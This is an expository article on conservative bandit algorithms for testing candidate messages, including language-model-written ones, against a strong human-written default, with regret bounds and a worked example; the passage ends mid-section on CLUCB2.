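# Safe exploration in recommendation bandits that start from a strong human-written baseline

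## Bandits, baselines and the two risks of exploring on live users

Safe exploration is the problem of learning which options work best by trying them on real users, while limiting how much worse off this leaves them. It arises in recommender systems, which decide which article, product or message each person sees. The only way to find out how people respond to a new option is to show it to some of them, and it may be worse than what they would otherwise have seen. This matters most where people have already written or chosen something good, because every user who gets an untested alternative misses out on that good option.

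Most of the mathematics comes from the study of multi-armed bandits. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. In the standard problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which lever to pull next. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the earliest bandit algorithm to 1933, when it was proposed for clinical trials, where some patients receive the worse treatment while doctors learn which one is better.

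### How a bandit works

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic model in which an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each round is one user's visit. The algorithm picks an arm, and the user's reaction gives a reward between 0 and 1. On a news site, the arms might be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each arm has a fixed true average reward that nobody knows in advance. The algorithm receives the reward only for the arm it picked, so how the same user would have reacted to another headline remains unknown.

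Many recommenders also have information about the user, such as location or past behaviour, before they choose an arm. This information is the context, and a rule that assigns an arm to each context is a policy. A headline that suits one group of readers may put off another, so the aim becomes finding a good policy rather than a single good arm.

The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best available option from the start. If M is the best arm's average reward and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm picked in round t, then

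R(T) = T × M − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) + …], summed over all T rounds.

Regret measures how far performance falls short of the best arm, which may not be the one already in use. Keeping regret low is therefore a different goal from doing no worse than before. A company that keeps a decent default forever still incurs regret if a better option was available.

Bandit algorithms explore because always picking the arm with the best record so far can leave them stuck on a weak one. Russo and colleagues simulated this greedy rule on three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with every estimate starting at 50%. Suppose the rule picks the 70% arm first and that arm succeeds twice. Its estimate rises above 50% while the other two stay there, so the rule picks it again. Its estimate then settles near 70%, still above the others, so the rule may never try the better arms.

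The crudest remedy is to show every arm to the same number of users and then commit to the one with the highest average. Slivkins calls performance during this exploration phase "terrible", because the worst arm gets as many users as the best, however badly it performs. The method's worst-case regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Methods that adjust exploration to the results so far reduce this to roughly the square root of T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a hundredfold increase in users multiplies the first bound by about 22 and the second by 10.

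### Confidence intervals and two ways of choosing

Adjusting to results requires a measure of how far to trust them. The standard measure is a confidence interval, a range around the observed average built to contain the true average with high probability. If 100 of 1,000 users respond to a message, the 95% interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals contain the true average, and the remaining 5% is the failure probability δ. The lower end of the interval is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average exceeds with high probability. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many users. The textbook interval assumes a sample size fixed beforehand, but in a bandit the number of users an arm receives depends on how well it did earlier. Slivkins deals with this by using wider intervals that hold for every arm at every possible sample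 size at once.

Upper-confidence-bound methods pick the arm whose average reward has the highest upper confidence bound. In UCB1, the best-known version, this bound is the observed average plus a radius of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of users and n is the number of times the arm has been shown. An arm can score well because its average is high or because few users have seen it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to pick it. As n grows, the radius shrinks and a poor arm falls behind, but this can take a long time when response rates are low. With 100,000 users in total and 1,000 on a given arm, the radius is about 15 percentage points, far more than the difference in response rate between most competing messages. By the time UCB1 has shown an arm with a 12% response rate to 1,000 users, it will have shown an 8% arm to about 630. Refined versions have tighter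 bounds for some kinds of reward, but any such method explores a good deal in its early rounds.

Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic estimate with a random one. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true response rate. With yes-or-no rewards and no prior knowledge, this is a beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the number of successes so far and one plus the number of failures. In each round, the algorithm draws one rate from each arm's distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and adds the resulting success or failure to that arm's count. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two arms have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the 600-success arm about 82%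 of the time, the barely tested arm about 18%, and the 400-success arm practically never. Uniform exploration would give the 400-success arm as many trials as the barely tested one, whose quality is still uncertain.

Both methods decide what to show each user, but neither establishes, with a known error rate, that one arm is better than another. That requires a statistical test, which can produce a false positive, a result that indicates a difference where none exists. The clearest way to observe false positives is an A/A experiment, which compares two groups of users who receive the identical version. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses such experiments on data from the social platform ShareChat to count the false positives that different metrics produce. At the conventional 5% error level, about one A/A comparison in twenty will look like a real difference.

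### What a strong human-written baseline changes

The bandit model treats all arms alike at the outset, but in practice one option usually has a history. Holzleitner and Leitner (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, studied a large Norwegian news organisation whose website combines articles chosen by editors with articles chosen by an algorithm. In the health-behaviour field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), psychologists wrote fixed message templates. One arrangement used Thompson sampling to choose among four behaviour change techniques for each participant, learning from helpfulness ratings of 1 to 5. Elsewhere the default may be a hand-built rule, such as sending the shorter reminder to anyone who ignored the last two. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, call whatever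 strategy a company already follows the baseline policy, and note that the company often has enough data to know well how that policy performs.

A randomly chosen candidate is about as good as a poor default, so trying one does no harm on average. But most candidates are worse than a good default, so the average user in the exploration group is worse off than they would be with the default. A good default also leaves less room for improvement, and smaller improvements take more users to detect. The number of users needed to tell two arms apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so a gain half as large takes about four times as many users.

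Recent field experiments at Meta give some indication of how often candidates fall short. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote ten of the versions. A language model produced the other 40, guided by a ranking model trained on past experiments, and human reviewers checked the slate. Even so, only six of the 40 machine-refined versions beat the best human-written one, and the version that the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd of 50.

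Product tests show similar results. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments produce a win in the two parts of the company that run some 80% of its tests. The paper's explanation is that years of optimisation have made improvements harder to find. The figure probably understates how often sincere attempts at improvement succeed, since many of the tests covered infrastructure changes that nobody expected users to prefer.

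The claim that the possible gain is small has weaker support. The best machine-refined email in the Meta experiment had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one, and two other experiments found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. An expert-written default can evidently leave a lot of room for improvement, at least in open rates on marketing messages. A small gain is a reasonable assumption for a default that people have already refined over many rounds, but it seems unsafe to treat it as a general fact about human writing.

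### A running example

Suppose an operator sends reminders using a message written by a person, and knows from long use that 10% of users respond to it. A language model has written twenty alternatives. One would get a response from 12% of users, four from 10% and fifteen from 8%, but the operator does not know which is which. This case is less favourable than the Meta experiment, where 15% of candidates beat the default (5% here) and the best gain was 45% (20% here).

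Suppose the operator explores uniformly, giving each candidate to 50 of the next 1,000 users and the human-written reminder to none of them.

| Candidates | True response rate | Users | Expected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 50 | 6 |
| 4 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 15 | 8% | 750 | 60 |
| All 20 | 8.6% on average | 1,000 | 86 |

The human-written reminder would have brought in 100 responses from the same users, so exploration loses about 14 responses per 1,000 users. Regret is larger, at 34, because it is measured against the 12% candidate, which would have brought in 120. Keeping the default for everyone loses nothing against the baseline, but it has a regret of 20 per 1,000 users until the better candidate is found. The operator can reduce the loss to 1.4 responses per 1,000 users overall by including only a tenth of users in the experiment, but learning then takes ten times as long.

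### Losing responses and replacing the default

Exploring caused the 14 lost responses. A separate risk, called false promotion, is that the operator later makes a candidate the new default when it is no better than the old one. Guarding against one of these risks does little to prevent the other.

An operator who has 100,000 users and cares only about limiting the responses lost during exploration might test the twenty candidates on 1,000 users, 50 each, and then give everyone else the candidate with the highest observed rate. The test loses 14 responses out of the 10,000 that the default would have earned from all users. But with only 50 users per candidate, there is about an even chance that at least one of the fifteen weak candidates gets eight or more responses, an observed rate of 16% or better, while the 12% candidate does that well only about one time in four. If an 8% candidate has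 the highest observed rate, the remaining 99,000 users will give about 1,980 fewer responses than they would have given to the default.

Now suppose an operator cares only about not replacing the default by mistake. The operator gives each candidate to 5,000 users and promotes one only on very strong statistical evidence. This makes a bad replacement unlikely, but the test uses all 100,000 users and loses about 1,400 responses. A stricter standard of evidence would make the test even longer.

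Lee and colleagues found the same separation in a simulation based on their email results, treating each version's observed open rate as its true rate. With ten human-written versions, 30 machine-refined ones and 100,000 emails, uniform allocation and Thompson sampling did equally well at the final choice, both ending with a version better than the best human-written one in essentially every run. But regret per email, measured in units of the average human-written version's open rate, was 0.442 under uniform allocation and 0.156 under Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling also had 66% less regret during the experiment than sending everyone the best human-written version would have had. That last result depends on the large gains available in the Meta data. If the best candidate is only slightly better than the default, exploration should take much longer to make up for its early losses.

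A good average over a whole experiment also doesn't protect the users who arrive first. Kazerouni and colleagues observe that reasonable bandit algorithms eventually find a good policy but don't guarantee how well they will perform before then, particularly at the beginning, when they explore most. They imagine a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic only while the loss against the company's current strategy stays below a threshold. An algorithm that explores too freely in its first weeks may be shut down before it has learned anything useful, so they require its total expected reward to stay above a fixed percentage of the baseline's at all times.

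## Keeping total reward close to the baseline

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced this requirement to bandit research. A company that can afford to lose 10% of its revenue could run its tests on a tenth of its traffic, but it would learn slowly. Wu and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could explore more than that by keeping track of what it has already earned.

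### The constraint and the exploration budget

Let μ₀ be the default's average reward and μ(aₜ), as before, that of the arm picked in round t. The cumulative constraint requires that, after every round t,

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The tolerance α is the fraction of the default's reward that the operator is willing to lose. Because the constraint applies after every round, an algorithm cannot lose heavily in the first week and make up for it later. The constraint applies only to total reward, so a single user may still get a very poor recommendation.

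The exploration budget is the left side of the constraint minus the right side, and the constraint holds as long as the budget isn't negative. Showing an arm changes the budget by that arm's average reward minus (1 − α)μ₀. In the running example with α = 0.05, each new user raises the required total by 0.095 responses.

| Message shown | Response rate | Change in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written default | 10% | +0.005 |
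| Best candidate | 12% | +0.025 |
| Four candidates as good as the default | 10% | +0.005 |
| Fifteen weak candidates | 8% | −0.015 |
| Candidate about which nothing is known, at worst | 0% | −0.095 |

Showing a weak candidate once uses up what three default showings add. But the operator doesn't know which candidates are weak, and a completely unknown one might get no responses, so to be safe the operator has to set aside 0.095 for it, which takes 19 default showings.

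### Building the budget first

The simplest plan is to use the default first and explore later. An operator who expects 100,000 users could send the default to the first 95,000 and try anything on the last 5,000. Even if none of those 5,000 responded, the total reward would still be 95% of what the default would have produced across all 100,000.

BudgetFirst, the naive rule that Wu and colleagues analyse, is designed to save less by using a known regret bound for ordinary bandit algorithms. An upper-confidence-bound method has a worst-case regret of about √(Kn), where K is the number of candidates and n is now the total number of users. BudgetFirst shows the default until the budget could cover that regret, then runs the ordinary algorithm without restriction. Each showing of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, so the saving phase takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds.

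In the running example, √(Kn) is about 1,400 responses, even without the logarithmic factor. Saving that much at 0.005 per user would take about 283,000 users, but the operator has only 100,000, so BudgetFirst would never try a candidate. More generally, each user in the saving phase may yield less reward than the best arm would, so the analysis multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 200 here.

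### Conservative UCB step by step

Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for each candidate's average reward. The lower bound is never below zero, because rewards cannot be negative.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound method would.
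3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be if it showed that arm. It counts μ₀ for every past default showing, the current lower bound for every past candidate showing, and the lower bound of the arm it is considering. It then subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the arm. Otherwise it shows the default.

The algorithm revalues all past candidate showings in every round. If a candidate's lower bound rises from 0 to 0.06 after 1,000 showings, the computed budget gains 60 responses at once.

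The guarantee follows from the third step. Wu and colleagues use intervals that hold for all candidates and all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest such interval has a radius of √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s) after a candidate has been shown s times. When the intervals hold, the true budget is at least as large as the computed one, so the constraint holds in every round.

In the running example, the first 19 users get the default and the 20th gets a candidate. This brings the algorithm's estimate of the budget back to zero, and the cycle repeats until some candidate's lower bound rises above zero. That takes a long time at low response rates. With δ = 0.05, the 12% candidate needs about 4,300 showings with the simple interval, or about 900 with a version tightened for yes-or-no rewards. Over the first 100,000 users, the twenty candidates get only 5,000 showings in total, about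 250 each. Conservative UCB therefore explores no more than a plain test on 5% of traffic would. Intervals designed for low response rates would raise the candidates' lower bounds above zero sooner.

This caution leaves most of the tolerance unused. If the candidates share the 5,000 showings about equally, they lose around 70 responses, while the constraint would have allowed a loss of 500. An operator who knew that the candidates average 8.6% could show them to 36% of users and still satisfy the constraint. Uncertainty about the candidates limits exploration here more than the harm they actually do.

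As data accumulate, each showing of a candidate draws less from the budget. Once the candidate's lower bound reaches 0.095, showing it no longer draws on the budget, and the algorithm can use it freely. With the tighter interval, the 12% candidate reaches this bound after about 29,500 showings. Wu and colleagues also suggest a practical improvement to the fourth step, in which the algorithm falls back on whichever arm has the highest lower bound instead of always using the default. They argue that this improves regret by at most a constant factor.

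### What the constraint costs in regret

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Conservative UCB over n users is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with n. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning which of K candidates is best, and an algorithm without any constraint pays it too. The second term is the price of the constraint. It is larger when there are more candidates to check, or when each default showing adds less to the budget. It is an added cost, whereas in the analysis of BudgetFirst the constraint multiplies the whole regret.

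Without constants and logarithms, the second term is 20/0.005 = 4,000 responses in the running example, and the first term exceeds it only after 800,000 users. Keeping the default for all of the first 100,000 users has a regret of 2,000 responses, so at that scale the bound does not guarantee that Conservative UCB does better than keeping the default. The bound is useful for showing how regret grows with traffic.

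The proof works by limiting how often the algorithm falls back on the default. Consider the last round in which it does so. The computed budget must have been about to go negative, so the default showings up to then had put in less than the candidates had drawn out. Up to constants, candidate i with average reward μᵢ can have drawn at most

s × ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(Ls)

after s showings. The first part is its true effect on the budget and the second allows for uncertainty. If the candidate drains the budget, the upper-confidence rule stops picking it after about 4L/Δᵢ² showings, where Δᵢ is its distance from the best arm, and this caps both parts. If the candidate adds to the budget, the first part is negative and grows in proportion to s, while the second grows only with the square root of s. The amount drawn then reaches a peak and falls. Either way each candidate can draw only a limited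 amount, apart from the slow growth of L, and so a limited number of default showings is enough to pay for all of them.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this kind in the worst case. Suppose that every candidate is slightly worse than the default, by an amount Δ. To distinguish such a candidate from one that is better by Δ, an algorithm must show it at least about 1/(4Δ²) times. Testing all K candidates this way loses K/(4Δ) in reward, while the constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀n. The proof chooses Δ so that the two amounts are equal. An algorithm that satisfies the constraint must then leave some candidate insufficiently tested, and it loses reward if that candidate is the good one. The resulting regret is at least K/(51.5αμ₀), or about 78 responses in the running example if one takes the constants at face value. The gap between 78 and 4,000 is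 wide, so we know how the added regret grows but not much about its size in a particular case.

The lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only at the end of the experiment. In practice, enforcing the constraint in every round adds further regret because it prevents early exploration.

#### Why a nearly optimal default makes caution cheap

The worst-case bound covers every possible set of arms, including those where the default is poor. A second bound in *Conservative Bandits* depends on the actual rewards. Let Δ₀ be the distance between the best arm and the default. Apart from a smaller term, the price of the constraint is then at most

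(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over all candidates of Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

Each fallback on the default adds Δ₀ to the regret, which is very little when the default is nearly as good as the best arm. The algorithm also drops clearly inferior candidates after showing them only a few times, so they require few fallbacks. In the running example, Δ₀ is 0.02 and each weak candidate has Δᵢ = 0.04, so each weak candidate adds 0.5 to the sum. If the best candidate had a response rate of 10.1% instead of 12%, each would add only about 0.05.

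This bound does have a gap. The best candidate always adds a full 1 to the sum, however small its advantage, unless the default is itself the best arm. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, closed it with a sharper worst-case price of

KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

and proved a matching lower bound, up to constants and logarithms. The price now falls to zero as the default approaches the best arm. With the same omissions as before, it is 3,200 responses in the running example, and about 670 if the best candidate is at 10.1%. For an operator with a strong human-written default, this is probably the most useful theoretical result on the cumulative constraint. The fallbacks themselves may remain frequent, though, so a small price in regret doesn't mean that the algorithm finds the better candidate quickly.

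Yang and colleagues also showed that BudgetFirst is better than its original analysis suggested. An exploring algorithm's deficit against the constraint grows at first, peaks, and then shrinks as the algorithm finds better arms, so the operator needs to save only enough for the peak. If regret after t exploratory rounds is √(Kt), the peak deficit in the running example is 200 responses, and saving that many takes 40,000 default showings instead of 283,000. A version of BudgetFirst that saves this amount has the best possible worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. But calculating the amount requires Δ₀, which the operator can't know before learning how good the candidates are.

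### What simulations show

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on five simulated arms. The default had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and the other three had 0.4. In one experiment they fixed the number of rounds at 10,000 and varied the tolerance, α. In another they set α = 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Each data point is the average of about 4,000 runs.

Conservative UCB had higher regret when the tolerance α was smaller, but with α = 0.1 it eventually performed nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm. Knowing the default's mean in advance made relatively little difference. BudgetFirst had to build a large budget before it could explore. Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds because it is designed to limit the loss only at the end.

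These conditions are much easier than those in the running example. The gaps between arms are 10 percentage points or more, and there are only four alternatives. At a 10% response rate with gaps of two points, every stage should take far longer.

In later simulations, ordinary algorithms again broke the constraint early and conservative ones didn't. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that, in experiments with yes-or-no rewards, an unconstrained upper-confidence-bound method explored heavily at the start and could push the budget well below zero. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies users who say which of two items they prefer. Over 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems, one conservative algorithm never violated the constraint and had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. Always recommending the baseline item led to 3.5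 times the regret of the conservative algorithm.

The second result probably overstates how well the method works by a little. The experimenters tuned the width of the confidence intervals on separate runs, choosing the settings with the lowest regret among those that satisfied the constraint. An operator with live users has no separate runs for checking whether the intervals are too narrow.

### When the default's own rate is uncertain

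The algorithm described so far requires a known μ₀. This is reasonable for a default message with a long record, but an operator may have just written a new default or moved to a new group of users. Wu and colleagues handle this by estimating the default's rate like any other arm's. When the algorithm sets the budget requirement, it uses the upper confidence bound on the default's rate to avoid setting the requirement too low. The regret bound keeps the same form, with a 7 in place of the 6.

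The first candidate still appears after 19 default showings. After 20 users, the constraint requires 95% of 20 default rewards, which is exactly what the 19 default showings are worth, whatever the default's rate is. Wu and colleagues' formula uses this by cancelling the default showings against the requirement before applying any bound.

A less careful calculation can waste a lot of the budget. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, gives the example of two identical options with the same confidence interval. If each option has 100 responses from 1,000 users, the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. Subtracting 95% of the default's upper bound from the candidate's lower bound gives about −0.032, so the candidate appears to use up budget. But this calculation counts the same uncertainty twice. Identical options must have the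 same true rate, so the candidate actually adds at least 0.004 to the budget.

Cheng bounds the difference between candidate and default directly. In a simulation where all options share five features, with 20 past observations of varied options and 200 new rounds, this cut fallbacks on the default from 88.2% of rounds to 19.4%. Revaluing past rounds with current data, similar to Conservative UCB's third step, cut them to 0.5%. When the 20 past observations were all of the default, the direct bound cut fallbacks from 94.1% to 91.8%, and revaluing past rounds cut them to 12.1%. This second case is closer to the situation of an operator with a well-established default, because the default's long record contains little information about other options.

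The improvement depends on the options sharing errors that cancel. In the running example, the algorithm learns about each message separately, so a candidate and the default share no such errors.

### Guarantees in expectation and against arbitrary rewards

Some operators may prefer a constraint on the average over all possible runs, without a separate failure probability. Conservative UCB can provide this if the operator sets δ = 1/n and tightens the tolerance to α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Even if the algorithm earned nothing whenever the intervals failed, its expected total would still be at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) = 1 − α of the default's. With 100,000 users and α = 0.05, the stricter tolerance is 0.04999, so the change is negligible.

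The adversarial setting is harder because candidates no longer have fixed average rewards. Their rewards can follow any sequence, even one designed to defeat the algorithm, while the default's reward is still a known constant. Confidence intervals are useless here because future rewards need not resemble past ones. Wu and colleagues instead let the algorithm explore only if the rewards it has already received would satisfy the constraint even if the next round's reward were zero.

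This works, but their bound on the reward it gives up grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In the running example, that is 40,000 instead of 200, before multiplying by the other factors in the bound. They left open whether the difference comes from the problem itself or from a weakness in the algorithm or its analysis.

### Losing only a logarithmic amount

Under the cumulative constraint, the permitted loss grows in proportion to traffic. At α = 0.05, it is 500 responses for 100,000 users and 5,000 for a million. An operator might prefer a loss that hardly grows with traffic.

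When the baseline always shows the same option, an algorithm that sees only the reward of the option it picked cannot keep its loss against the baseline constant and still guarantee sublinear regret against all the other options (Lattimore, 2015, cited in Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). If the algorithm can lose only a few responses, it can't show the other options often enough to detect a small improvement. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), Müller, Schneider and colleagues found that both guarantees are possible if the baseline is a random mixture that gives every option some positive probability. Their algorithm loses at most one unit of reward against the mixture in expectation, while its regret against the best option grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds.

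*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to semi-bandits, where the algorithm picks a set of items, such as a slate of articles, and gets feedback on each one. Its algorithm, DUET, doesn't require knowing in advance how many users will arrive or whether rewards follow a stable pattern. The baseline must show every item with some minimum probability c, but it doesn't have to use every possible slate. If editors rotate between slates {1, 2} and {2, 3}, DUET can also learn about {1, 3}.

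DUET follows the baseline in some rounds and a learning algorithm in the rest, starting with equal shares. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a set limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts with a smaller share for the learner. If the learner stays within the limit and the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best fixed option, DUET doubles the learner's share. The learner therefore gets a larger share only after it has built up an estimated gain over the baseline, and these gains cover nearly all of what it might lose with the larger share. With one item per user, the uncovered loss is at most two responses for each limit DUET tries. Because the limit doubles each time, the number of limits grows only with the logarithm of T.

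DUET's expected loss against the baseline is at most 2 × (3 + log₂(2T/c)), with the logarithm rounded up. Suppose the operator's existing policy sends the human-written reminder to 90% of users and each of the twenty candidates to 0.5%. Over 100,000 users, DUET would lose at most 58 responses in expectation against that policy, but the policy gets 140 fewer responses than the human-written reminder would alone. The total of 198 is well below the 500 that the cumulative constraint allows, but most of it comes from exploration already in the baseline.

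The result is therefore more useful to an editorial team that already rotates many items than to an operator with one trusted message. Hu and colleagues prove that the requirement cannot simply be dropped, because if the baseline always shows one option, keeping the loss logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T against the best option. Their guarantees on learning are also very loose at realistic scales. The bound for arbitrary rewards multiplies √T by the cube of a logarithmic factor, and that cube is about 24,000 in the example above. The protection applies to the average over possible runs at any horizon fixed in advance, so a single deployment may do worse.

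### Where the premises can fail

The guarantee for Conservative UCB holds only if average rewards stay the same. Suppose an operator enters last year's 10% as the default's rate, but the season has raised it to 13%. The algorithm still uses 9.5% as its minimum, so it can earn 27% less than the default would have without registering a violation. Showing the default to a random share of current users throughout the experiment would reveal the change, but leave less traffic for candidates.

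Candidates' response rates can also change, for instance when a message loses its novelty, and the cumulative constraint allows earlier gains to offset later losses. If the 12% candidate has been shown 100,000 times, it has added 2,500 responses to the budget. If its rate then fell to 6%, the algorithm could show it to another 71,000 users before the true budget ran out, losing more than 2,800 responses compared with the default. The algorithm's lower bound would probably stop it sooner, but an average that includes 100,000 old showings changes slowly.

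The confidence intervals must also be valid. The proof requires independent noise of limited size, and reminders sent repeatedly to the same people, or to people who talk to each other, may not satisfy this. Cheng's simulations had no violations in any conservative variant, but Cheng notes that they don't establish robustness to changing rewards or to a wrong assumption about the noise. Operators also have a reason to make the intervals too narrow. In the running example, valid intervals limit exploration to 5% of users for a very long time, and narrower ones would speed it up but weaken the guarantee.

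Even with valid intervals, the constraint applies to expected reward rather than the actual number of responses, which determines how much money the company receives. The default alone is expected to bring in 100 responses from 1,000 users, but there is about a 28% chance of getting fewer than 95.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) therefore applies the constraint to received rewards and satisfies it with certainty. Its algorithm, GenCB, shows a candidate only if the total received so far would be sufficient even after a reward of zero. Counting actual rewards also lets GenCB explore much more than Conservative UCB. In the running example, showing a candidate that gets no response reduces the margin above the required total by 0.095, but a response immediately adds 0.905, enough to offset nine unanswered showings. In simulations with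 24 to 144 candidates, GenCB fell back on the default less often and had significantly lower regret.

The certainty comes from assuming that the default gives a known constant reward, or at least one within a known range above zero. This is true of a bank deposit but not of a reminder, because nine out of ten users ignore even the human-written one, and no algorithm can guarantee a response from the first user. Operators could still run GenCB and count 0.1 responses each time they show the default. The constraint would then apply to the candidates' actual responses plus the default's expected ones, so chance could still push the actual total below 95% of the default's expected total, especially in the first few thousand users.

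## Comparing with the baseline when users differ

A response rate of 10% is an average over people who may react differently. Suppose the human-written reminder gets a response from 10% of both regular and new users, while one candidate gets one from 13% of regular users and 4% of new ones. If 30% of users are new, the candidate averages 10.3%. An algorithm that compares only averages would eventually send the candidate to everyone, and new users would respond 60% less often than before. An algorithm that also uses data on which users are new could send the candidate only to regular users and keep the human-written reminder for new ones, for an average of 12.1%.

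When users differ, the cumulative constraint must change to require that total expected reward stay above (1 − α) times what the default would have earned from the same users, in the order they arrived. This still limits only the total, so sending the candidate to everyone would satisfy it even though new users would be worse off.

### A linear model and its confidence set

Twenty candidates and ten groups of users make 200 response rates, too many to learn one at a time from a modest number of responses. The usual remedy is to describe each pairing of user and message by a list of d numbers, called features, and to assume that expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

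expected reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The coefficients θ are unknown, unlike the features φ. In the example above, three features are enough: a constant 1, a 1 if the message is the candidate, and a 1 if the message is the candidate and the user is new. With coefficients of 0.10, 0.03 and −0.09, the model gives 10% for the default, 13% for the candidate with regular users and 4% for the candidate with new users. A linear model can therefore represent a message that suits some users and not others, but only if it includes a feature that captures the difference.

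The algorithm estimates the coefficients by least squares and surrounds the estimate with a confidence set, the collection of all coefficient lists that remain plausible given the data. Kazerouni and colleagues use a standard construction. If V is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past observations, the set contains every θ for which

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, where β = σ√(d ln((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + B√λ.

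Here θ̂ is the estimate, m the number of observations, σ the size of the noise, and λ a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and coefficient vectors, respectively. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true coefficients in every round. The lower confidence bound for a pairing with features φ is its estimated reward minus β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

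This last quantity is small when past observations had similar features, even if nobody has yet shown that message to that kind of user. The set also covers messages that didn't exist when the experiment began. Cheng points out that it remains valid for candidates produced in response to earlier results, and that it needs no correction for the number of candidates. That would suit an operator whose language model keeps writing new reminders, as long as the features capture what makes one reminder better than another.

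### CLUCB step by step

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, conservative linear UCB or CLUCB, assumes at first that the operator knows the default's expected reward for each arriving user. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the option with the highest reward under any coefficients in the confidence set.
2. It adds that option's features to those of all the candidates it has shown so far, and finds the coefficients in the set that make the total reward of this whole collection as low as possible.
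3. It adds the known rewards of past default showings to this lowest total.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α) times the default's total for all users so far, including the current one, it shows the option and updates the confidence set. Otherwise it shows the default.

The second step uses a single worst-case set of coefficients for the whole collection. Choosing the worst coefficients separately for each past round would give a lower total, because coefficients that are bad for one round may be good for another.

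The default's long record helps little with this, because showing a message with features (1, 0, 0) ten thousand times provides information about only the first coefficient.

CLUCB falls back on the default only a finite number of times, however long it runs. Let r be the default's lowest expected reward for any user, and let Δ_min and Δ_max be the smallest and largest distances between the default and the best option for a user. As in the proof for Conservative UCB, consider the last fallback, here after n earlier fallbacks and m rounds of exploration. The test has just failed, which implies, leaving out constants and logarithms, that

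αr × n ≤ d√m − (αr + Δ_min) × m.

The right side rises to a peak of the order of d²/(αr + Δ_min) and then falls, so n can be at most of the order of d²/(αr(αr + Δ_min)). Each fallback adds at most Δ_max to the regret, and the total regret over T users is of the order of

d√T + d²Δ_max / (αr(αr + Δ_min)).

The second term doesn't grow with T at all, whereas in Wu and colleagues' bound the price of the constraint grew slowly with traffic.

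The limit on fallbacks is finite but can be very large. With five features, a default at 10%, α = 0.05 and a Δ_min of zero because the default is the best option for some users, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 28 million, before a logarithmic factor that makes it larger. A strong default also improves the regret bound less than it did in the results for identical users. If the human-written message is ideal for 99% of users and ten percentage points below the best option for the rest, Δ_max is 0.10, and the bound assigns that regret to every fallback, as if each had gone to someone in the 1%. Actual regret would probably be much lower.

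In simulations of 40,000 rounds, Kazerouni and colleagues gave 100 options four random features each and made the tenth-best option the default. CLUCB first followed the default and then approached the performance of the unconstrained algorithm, sooner when α was larger. It never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds. The options and their features stayed the same, so the simulations show how well CLUCB shares information between options but don't test it on users who differ.

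### Counting received rewards and choosing among safe options

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* found that CLUCB often kept showing the default for far longer than the constraint required. When a simulated version for separate arms could check the constraint exactly, its regret was almost the same as with no constraint. Most of the cost therefore came from loose estimates. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes. (Kazerouni and colleagues use the same name for their own method for unknown baselines, which is a different algorithm.)

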